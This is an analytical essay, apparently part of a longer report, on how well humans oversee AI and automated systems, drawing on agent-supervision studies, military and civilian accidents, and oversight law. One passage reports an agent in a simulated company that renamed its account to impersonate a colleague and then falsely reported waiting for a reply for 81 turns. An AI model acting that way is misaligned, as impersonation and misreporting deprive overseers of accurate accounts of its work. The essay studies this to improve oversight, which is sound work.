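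Agents also give people more actions to supervise. An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users have to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off approval completely in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for the newer users.

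Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt. But the figures don't measure how many mistakes people missed. People who kept using the agent for 750 sessions may also have been unusually trusting from the start.

The amount of review that agents need is changing quickly. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They probably intervened less because there was less to correct, though a decline in vigilance would also have lowered the number.

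Review was also less common where the work was harder. Among customers who built their own systems on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agency whose agents took 10,000 actions a day would have about 80 irreversible actions to approve daily, and a few people could read those properly. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher in an office that pays benefits or issues legal notices. A model made these classifications. The data end in early 2026, when half of all Claude Code turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so they may understate the work of reviewing longer tasks.

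In long tasks, a mistake can occur long before its effects are visible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the source of each failure. The typical error occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

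One example comes from a simulated software company, where an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read only the latest report would have thought the agent was waiting for an unresponsive colleague.

A person who read the whole record could have caught many of these errors, but few people would have the time. Wang and colleagues left out seven records of more than 200,000 characters because they thought neither a person nor a model would read them in one pass. Reading 200,000 characters takes more than two hours at a normal speed. Their study covered only failures, so its figures don't show how often agents fail. A model's account of where an error began may also be wrong.

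### Measuring change over months

An experiment that lasts one session measures how people use a tool that is new to them. It can't show how they would use it after a thousand correct outputs, or how well they would work if they then lost it. Wang and Baiocchi define the global effect as the sum of the immediate and habituation effects described earlier. They also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. A negative value indicates lost skill.

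Suppose an agency measures four groups of officials in the twelfth month of a trial.

| Officials' history with the tool | Correct decisions in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Received it this month | 86% |
| Had it all year | 83% |
| Had it until this month, then lost it | 76% |

The four effects, in percentage points, are:

immediate effect = 86 − 80 = +6

habituation effect = 83 − 86 = −3

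global effect = 83 − 80 = +3

skilling effect = 76 − 80 = −4

Here the tool still helps after a year, but only half as much as a one-session experiment would suggest. When it breaks down, officials do worse than if they had never used it.

The staggered trial described earlier, in which some officials gain or lose the tool at different times, can estimate all four effects. Wang and Baiocchi call it a "stepped double wedge". With monthly changes over a year, there are 24 possible schedules, so the trial needs at least 24 officials to cover them all and many more for precise results. A small agency might do better to compare only officials who always have the tool with those who never do, though it would then learn nothing about lost skill.

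A negative habituation effect could mean that officials have begun to follow the tool blindly or to ignore it, and the design does not show which. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out, but planting errors and recording which correct outputs officials reject would be more reliable. Their measures also assume that the tool stays the same throughout the trial, so they can show how people change with exposure but not how people respond as the AI improves.

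A cheaper method is to test the same people without AI at intervals. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) defines a drift rate as the change in a person's unaided performance divided by the time between tests. If an official's unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 77% in six months, the drift rate is −0.5 percentage points a month. Di Santi and Florida have tried the measure only in a computer simulation. It would also need a comparison group, since harder cases alone could lower unaided accuracy.

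An agency would have to run two versions of the tool side by side for at least a year to separate the effect of time from the effect of a better tool. Within Wang and Baiocchi's design, it could randomly assign teams to the old or new version and plant equally difficult errors in both. Independent experts would judge how serious the real errors were. The agency would also need to test how officials handle files without the tool.

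Frequent tests could distort the results, because planted errors may keep people alert and unaided work gives them practice. Some teams should therefore face these tests only at the beginning and end. If officials caught fewer planted errors at the end but still decided files well without the tool, the likely problem would be attention, and the agency could plant errors more often or lighten the caseload. If their unaided decisions had also got worse compared with those of officials who never had the tool, they would need regular practice without it.

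## What accidents and official failures show about reliance

Accident investigations provide the evidence about how people rely on a system when their lives are at risk, as when a missile crew has to decide whether an approaching aircraft is about to attack them. Trials with planted errors can't reproduce those conditions. Investigators can sometimes establish what the system displayed, how long people had and what they did.

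### Two air-defence crews

Kahn and colleagues compare two similar systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, because the two services ran them in nearly opposite ways. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, can label them as friendly or hostile, and can fire without a human command if their operators choose that mode.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. Their own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they knew less than usual about what else was flying nearby. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British board of inquiry, and they fired, killing both airmen. The board found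 that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad and that the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. It also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing.

Less than two weeks later, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 that Patriot had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

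The Army had prepared its crews to act this way. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default mode because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics described the training as rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews little reason to doubt the system. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

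The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software did not suit the mission. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If every flight had passed a battery and Patriot had mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have faced about four false targets and nine real ones. Crews learn from missile-attack drills that hesitation is fatal, but the drills do not teach them that nearly a third of their targets might be friendly.

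On 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system correctly tracked the airliner and recorded it climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. But a crew member linked the track to a military code and identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter, and others reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. The missiles killed all 290 people on board.

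The correct altitude was available, but not on the large displays in front of the captain. Crew members had to read it from small screens and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The official investigation suggested that stress and expectation had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier.

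Kahn and colleagues present the Navy as an organisation biased towards human judgement. Several sailors help identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it automatically. A training manual tells them that the identification equipment may be malfunctioning, and that they must assume an unidentified contact is an enemy if time is short. But the manual dates from 1991, so it is weak evidence of what the *Vincennes* crew had learned three years earlier. The crew also seem to have misread Aegis, or believed colleagues who had misread it, rather than distrusted it, so telling them to trust the system more might not have helped.

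In these cases, crews with opposite habits both shot down the wrong aircraft, but we can't tell which habit is safer because the crews faced different conditions. The Patriot crew had about a quarter as much time as the Navy crew, and its screen showed a wrong label, while the Navy crew had correct data. A Navy crew in the Patriot crew's position might well have fired too.

### Drivers and pilots

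In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to stop the car reacting to false alarms. The car sounded an alert to the operator 0.2 seconds before impact.

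That alert was useless, so the operator had to rely on watching the road. The NTSB thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone for much of the trip.

The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and a failure to counter their complacency. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the previous autumn. Cameras in the cars recorded the operator, but managers rarely looked at the footage. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. In court, the operator served as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although the investigators had also blamed the company.

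Tesla's customers had even less supervision. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. According to Kahn and colleagues, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. American regulators later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts. Drivers did not have to pass a test and could skip the written summary. Four months later, the regulators opened an investigation into the update.

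Airline pilots train for years, but their training may not prevent an accident if the manufacturer has wrongly predicted what they will do. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max to stop the aircraft stalling, and did not explain the change well to pilots. When a sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had relied on pilots to counter such a malfunction, but the NTSB found that they did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it classified the hazards.

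The pilots of Air France Flight 447 made a different mistake by not acting on correct stall warnings. Kahn and colleagues attribute this partly to a flurry of other alerts. The stall warning was also confusing. French investigators found that it stopped when the measured speed fell very low and came back when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response. The crew had less than four and a half minutes between losing the autopilot and hitting the sea.

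### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Airwars casualty record *USIR260228a* (2026) lists at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. Within a week, an American military review, still in its early stages, indicated that the United States was responsible.

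The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and American databases still listed the compound as a military site. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, an official explained that specialist analysts choose such sites years in advance and that an entry may then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. Planners can then use the Maven Smart System, targeting software built by the American company Palantir, to generate target lists from the database. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

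*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, lists some of the evidence against the entry. Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings at the school by 2018. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The planners may never have seen this note.

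Commanders did have a more general warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that told users to verify old intelligence again. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets.

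It is harder to establish how long anyone spent on the school. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel on lists begun earlier. Erfan reports that staff used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a normal procedure in which people recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They could request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if something looked wrong, but it was unclear whether anyone had done so for Minab.

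The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). An investigating officer had reportedly submitted a first version in April. One American official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), citing Bloomberg's investigation, reports that officials involved in the review described a cascade of preventable failures, including over-reliance on AI. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

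Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. If Palantir is right that Maven wasn't meant to do this, they had delegated a check to software that didn't perform it, then taken the absence of a warning as reassurance. That would be a clear case of over-reliance, and an omission error. But it doesn't fit easily with the account of commanders who saw warnings and went ahead. The two accounts may describe different people, and only the commanders who saw warnings would have deliberately accepted the risk.

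Albergotti's sources gave a third explanation in March, six months before Bloomberg's report. They blamed the human analysts who failed to notice the school or record it in the database, and argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake. A simple internet search might have revealed the school. The intelligence was out of date in every account, so planners working by hand from the same list could also have chosen the school, though a slower process might have given someone time to look at a recent photograph.

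Erfan reports that the Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. The cut was a management decision that better use of Maven would not have reversed.

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Central Command also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The new check could well catch the next outdated entry, but staff may also come to trust targets that it doesn't flag. Someone therefore needs to measure how often it fails to flag a school.

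### Twenty seconds or an independent examination

In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds reviewing each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

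The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal definitions. Both accounts could be true, because the military described what the procedure requires and the officer described what happened in practice.

If the officer's account is accurate, confirming that a target is male could expose an error only when Lavender had marked a woman. The check can't distinguish a militant from a man with a similar name or a phone that a militant once used, however honestly the reviewer carries it out.

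The officers also said that the army checked a sample of several hundred names from Lavender's lists, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved the lists and told its staff to use them. At that rate, as many as 3,700 of the 37,000 people could have been wrongly marked. In the experiments mentioned earlier, Israeli military personnel showed strong aversion to an AI targeting aid, so a general tendency to trust machines is a doubtful explanation for such brief reviews.

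### Arrests and benefit claims

Police usually have days or weeks to check a facial-recognition match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop 15 months earlier. Software had matched a blurry image from the shop's security video to his old driving-licence photo. The match came with a notice that it was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. Officers showed a line-up of six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. The contractor picked Williams, and the police held him for about 30 hours.

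The line-up added little independent evidence because the software searches for the face that most resembles the one in the video, so an innocent person it selects will probably look like the thief to a human too. Officers could have asked Williams where he was on the day of the theft, which would not have depended on what he looked like.

In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a similar match and line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the victim had not described a pregnant woman. The arresting officers could see this contrary evidence, which makes the case a much clearer commission error.

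By January 2025, the *Washington Post* had identified at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial-recognition matches. It also found 15 police departments that had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed not to arrest anyone or run a line-up based on a match alone. These rules restrict how police can use a match, whereas the notice on Williams's match had only warned that the evidence was weak.

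Dutch officials relied on a model's risk scores for much longer. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits, and sent the riskiest to an official for review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the official received no explanation for a high score. An official who is told that an application is high-risk, but not why, may keep looking until a missing signature or a small discrepancy seems to confirm it.

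The authority often reclaimed a whole year's benefit or more because of minor mistakes, and tens of thousands of parents fell into debt or were falsely accused of fraud. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

Over-reliance on the model does not explain all of this. Harsh recovery rules applied whether a person or the model had selected the family, and courts upheld those rules for years. Officials had also pursued groups of parents through investigations that did not start with the model. Even a reviewer who trusted the model exactly as much as was warranted would still have had to apply the rules after finding a missing signature.

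Kahn and colleagues describe a related failure at the British Post Office that involved ordinary accounting software rather than AI. They count 736 wrongful prosecutions of sub-postmasters, who run local branches, based on the faulty software. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had stolen or committed fraud than that the software was wrong. Each new shortfall could look like more evidence of dishonesty, but the growing number of cases should have made managers suspect the software.

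### What accidents can't show

Accident reports can't show how often people fail to stop a machine's errors, because the reports cover only the errors that people missed. Suppose reviewers missed ten fatal errors. The accident reports would be the same whether the reviewers had caught 990 others, for a catch rate of 99%, or ten others, for a rate of 50%.

Errors that people catch seldom leave much of a record. The day before the first 737 Max crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down and landed safely. Investigators studied that flight closely because the aircraft crashed the next morning. If mechanics had fixed the sensor overnight, few people would have heard of the flight.

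A list of famous accidents will also make over-reliance look more common, compared with under-reliance, than it is, because mistakes from under-reliance tend to be less visible. Shooting down an airliner makes headlines, but when a reviewer rejects a correct fraud alert or a sound diagnosis, the person harmed usually never finds out.

Knowing the outcome distorts judgements about what people should have noticed. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told how a historical episode ended thought the ending had been more predictable than people who had not been told. If 800 out of 1,000 targets carried the same alert before the Minab strike, the alert did little to distinguish the school from the other targets, however damning it looks now. Bypassing 800 alerts might be an even worse decision than bypassing one, but it would be a decision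 to fight with old intelligence rather than a failure to spot a clue.

The word "over-reliance" can hide that difference. Patriot crews followed a doctrine of firing quickly, Israeli officers described a policy of accepting Lavender's lists, and Uber chose to put one person in each car. Training individual reviewers to be more sceptical would not have changed any of these decisions. Investigators should ask who set the time limit and who knew the error rate before they conclude that an operator trusted a machine too much.

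Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Central Command could check ordinary strikes as well as disastrous ones by recording how many targets reviewers removed, how many alerts they dismissed, and what later imagery showed about a random sample of targets. It could also mix the Minab file with files on genuine military sites and have officers who don't know the outcome review them in the same amount of time the original reviewers had. If most of them approved the school, the fault would lie mainly in the file or the deadline, and replacing the original reviewers would help very little.

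## What governments require of human oversight

Few laws or policies would require an agency to carry out the checks Lewis recommends. Most rules on human oversight require a person to review or supervise the AI, and some also require that person to have training, information and the power to intervene. Hardly any require evidence that the person catches errors.

The difference matters when an agency cuts its staff. Suppose 20 officials spend five minutes on each file, and the agency halves the team without reducing the caseload. A human still reviews every file, but for only two and a half minutes. The agency still complies with a rule that requires just a human reviewer, even if the smaller team catches half as many errors.

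### What would make oversight effective

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by 20 researchers in fields including psychology, computer science and law, judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. It builds on four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out in 2024. An overseer needs access to the relevant information, the power to change the outcome, the fitness to do the job at that moment, and motives that suit the role.

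Any one of these can be missing when the others are present. Dutch officials lacked information when the childcare benefits model gave them a high score without a reason. The analyst who noticed the changes at the Minab school had the information, but recorded it where it couldn't affect the target list. Uber's operator could have braked but was looking at a phone. The freelancers in Almog's experiment had the information and the power to switch answers, but rejected good advice because they feared looking unsure of themselves.

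The framework divides the overseer's work into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In its hospital example, a radiologist checks an AI's reading of a scan, judges whether an error could harm the patient, decides whether to override the AI, and corrects the report. Monitoring fails if evidence of an error is missing, or if the radiologist overlooks or misreads it. Intervention fails if the radiologist lacks the authority or skill, or if no useful action is possible in time. Over longer periods, a safety officer looks for patterns in the tool's errors, and a committee can restrict its use to certain patients.

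The researchers also wrote a template for documenting this, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, using it showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These trials tested whether people could use the template, not whether it reduced harm. An agency could complete the template and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

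The EU's data protection supervisor uses a similar definition. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) calls oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". The paper describes several common assumptions as flawed, including that automation doesn't influence human judgement and that operators have the authority to decide. It offers no legal interpretation, so agencies don't have to meet its definition.

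### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is binding, and its oversight rules cover high-risk systems, including many that governments use for benefits, asylum and policing. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

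Making people aware of over-reliance is a weak remedy for it. In Vicente and Matute's research, people who knew roughly how often the AI was wrong still followed much of its wrong advice. A provider could probably meet Article 14's awareness requirement with a warning in the manual.

The phrase "can be" also limits what providers have to do. They must make effective oversight possible, while a separate article requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article expressly requires anyone to test whether those people catch errors. A regulator might still be able to demand such a test, because the Act's risk management rules require providers to test that their systems comply with the Act's other requirements, including Article 14. The regulator would then have to choose between a cheap checklist and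 an expensive experiment, as Langer, Lazar and Baum described.

Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition from security cameras. An agency may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But both people may repeat the software's mistake, as the security contractor did in Robert Williams's case. If EU or national legislators consider the two-person check disproportionate, they can also drop it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match is most likely to lead to arrest or detention.

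Agencies do not have to comply with these requirements yet. The rules for benefits, asylum and policing were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use when the rules start. Under the same regulation, organisations have to take measures that help staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it sufficiently.

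Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had since published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore have no official European standard for what effective oversight involves.

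### American civilian agencies

American civilian agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), a memorandum usually known by its number, M-25-21. The White House budget office issued it in April 2025 and gave agencies a year to document that they had applied its safeguards to "high-impact" AI. Agencies must stop any use that doesn't comply or obtain a waiver for it. The memorandum doesn't apply to AI that is part of a national security system.

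For high-impact AI, agencies must test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. They must also assess its impact, monitor it, train and assess the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight, and offer appeals. The table compares these requirements and those of the EU's AI Act with the four conditions for effective oversight.

| Condition | EU AI Act | M-25-21 |
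|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Operators receive training in interpreting the output |
| Power to change the outcome | Overseers can disregard, reverse or stop the system | Agencies ensure suitable intervention, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Fitness for the task | Competence, training and support, but no minimum time per case | Periodic training and assessment for the specific system, but no minimum time per case |
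| Suitable motives | Awareness of automation bias, but no rule on targets or incentives | Accountability, but no rule on targets or incentives |
| Evidence that overseers catch errors | Not expressly required | Not expressly required, though agencies must assess operators |

M-25-21 comes closer to requiring evidence. An agency could assess its operators by planting errors in their work and counting how many they find. But the memorandum doesn't clearly rule out giving them a multiple-choice quiz instead, or testing only the software.

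The AI Act might have changed part of what went wrong in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Article 14 would have required a system whose scores officials could interpret and disregard, giving them more information and clearer authority. It would not have changed the harsh recovery rules or the suspicion that a high score created. It also would not have required anyone to test officials by mixing honest applications into the high-risk pile and checking whether they cleared them.

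### When a reviewer exempts the tool

The safeguards in M-25-21 apply only to tools that an agency classes as high-impact. A tool is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including biometric identification and hiring decisions, but an official can conclude in writing that a particular tool doesn't meet the definition. An agency can class a tool as high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision or action.

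The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used this flexibility for several tools, including some that immigration and border agents use. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) reports that the department did not classify these tools as high-impact, on the ground that it didn't fully rely on their output. One of them is a surveillance tower, built by the defence company Anduril, that watches the border and alerts agents when it detects what is probably a person. According to Froude, the department explained that the AI only tells agents when something it was trained to detect is present. On this reasoning, the tower resembles a motion sensor, and the agents decide how to respond to the alert.

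Froude, a research analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, makes two arguments against this. The broader one is that people can't review an AI's output independently, because they can't unsee it and don't know what the system left out. Research on anchoring supports part of this claim, but influence alone doesn't make an output a principal basis for a decision. If any influence were enough, nearly every tool would be high-impact. In Dane County, the score had some influence, but the judge would probably have reached most of the same decisions without it.

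Froude's argument about the tower itself is stronger. Agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. An agent can look at the image and dismiss a false alarm, but nobody reviews the scenes that didn't trigger an alert. The dispute is then about whether the decision that matters is sending agents to a place or arresting someone. The alert may well be the principal basis for sending them, while an arrest also depends on what they find when they arrive. Froude argues that even an encounter with armed agents can significantly affect a migrant's rights. If so, the tower belongs in the high-impact class.

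The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, reasons more carefully than the department in its August guidance on tools that evaluate applicants, described in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM argues that a tool's output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. It adds that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool. The exemption comes from the official's review, which gives the decision its own justification.

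That distinction is sensible if the review really is independent. But a tool that isn't high-impact escapes the requirements for testing and monitoring, which are the agency's best way to find out whether officials review the tool's output independently. An agency can therefore avoid having to check whether its reviewers are independent by assuming that they are. Green's complaint that oversight policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable applies here.

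Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that several agencies reason the same way, and that summaries and recommendations about an applicant will probably strongly influence who gets the job. Anex-Ries also praised the guidance for giving agencies clear instructions. Both Anex-Ries and OPM point out that the high-impact label doesn't prohibit a tool. An agency that is confident in its reviewers would lose some time and money by accepting the label, but it would gain evidence that its reviewers are effective.

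FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a Homeland Security directive in effect since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, even its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. M-25-21 requires agencies to justify waivers of its own safeguards in writing, recertify them every year, report them to the budget office and generally publish a summary. Those duties may limit some of the department's waivers, but they don't cover tools outside the high-impact class.

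British data-protection law creates a similar incentive to claim that a human reviewer's involvement is meaningful. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". People affected by a significant decision of this kind have the right to receive information about it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These particular safeguards don't apply if the human involvement is meaningful.

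DWP can reasonably argue that its checks on benefit advances meet this test, because officials examine the information without seeing the model's score and can approve the payment. But an official can be meaningfully involved and still make inaccurate decisions, for example by studying every file and wrongly refusing half of the honest claimants.

### Military rules and the UN talks

Military policies more readily allow machines to act without approval. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person doesn't have to approve each shot, but the directive requires realistic testing, operator training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

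The testing requirement could produce good evidence about operators if the trials include the system errors they will face in use. A trial of Patriot with thousands of friendly flights and a few real missiles might have exposed the problem that killed three airmen in 2003. But the directive sets no minimum for how many false targets a crew must reject. And because it applies to weapons, software that recommends targets to people, such as Maven, appears to fall largely outside it.

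A 2022 policy from Britain's Ministry of Defence calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits before it operates. The policy gives the example of a warship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the defences may have to fire faster than a person can react. The ministry doesn't require a person to approve the shot in such a case, so the relevant evidence is about the people who set the limits and the tests they relied on. A 2024 directive on dependable AI sets out how defence teams should put the policy into practice.

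The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI is not legally binding. Under its provision on automation bias, states should train personnel so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of their systems (quoted in Kahn et al.). A state could comply by running a course, even if the course didn't work. Skitka's most thorough training helped students resist some wrong instructions from an automated aid, but not notice events that the aid failed to flag. A commander who knew only that every operator had completed such a course would not know that they might still miss those events.

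A provisional text from UN talks on autonomous weapons, dated May 2025 and also quoted by Kahn and colleagues, would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This comes closer to requiring evidence, because a state can't detect automation bias without observing how its operators respond to wrong output. However, the word "or" would let a state choose mitigation, such as a training course, without measuring the bias.

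On 21 November 2026, governments at the U.N. talks on autonomous weapons agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments have not decided whether they will be binding. Negotiators may change or drop the 2025 wording on automation bias.

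### Agencies without enough reviewers

Even a weak requirement for human review takes up staff time. If an AI produces 10,000 outputs a week and each takes five minutes to check, the checking takes about 833 hours, or the full working week of 21 people. Some officials no longer think their agencies can spare that much staff time.

*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, who spoke at a conference in October. Rojas called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cutbacks, adding that "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to staff.

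Rojas would give AI agents minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only if the agency had analysed its networks, isolated the sensitive parts and adopted a good framework for managing risk. Staff could then monitor the networks and tools continuously. These precautions are sensible against an agent that breaks into other systems or falls under an attacker's control, but they are much less useful against an ordinary wrong decision. An agent with permission to reject loan applications can reject the wrong one without doing anything that a network monitor would detect.

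Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, took the other side at the same event. He supported keeping humans in the loop and compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible. His argument is about who is responsible for harm, and it applies whether or not a reviewer could have prevented that harm. Phogat's agency is part of Homeland Security, which has cited its agents' role as a reason not to classify tools as high-impact.

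Without the reviewer, the agency would also lose that justification. If a tool rejected loan applications by itself, an agency could hardly deny that the tool's output was a principal basis for the decision. M-25-21 would then require testing, monitoring and suitable human oversight. An agency that couldn't provide the oversight would have to stop using the tool unless its chief AI officer waived the requirement in writing, after finding that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

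## How evidence about users enters a safety case

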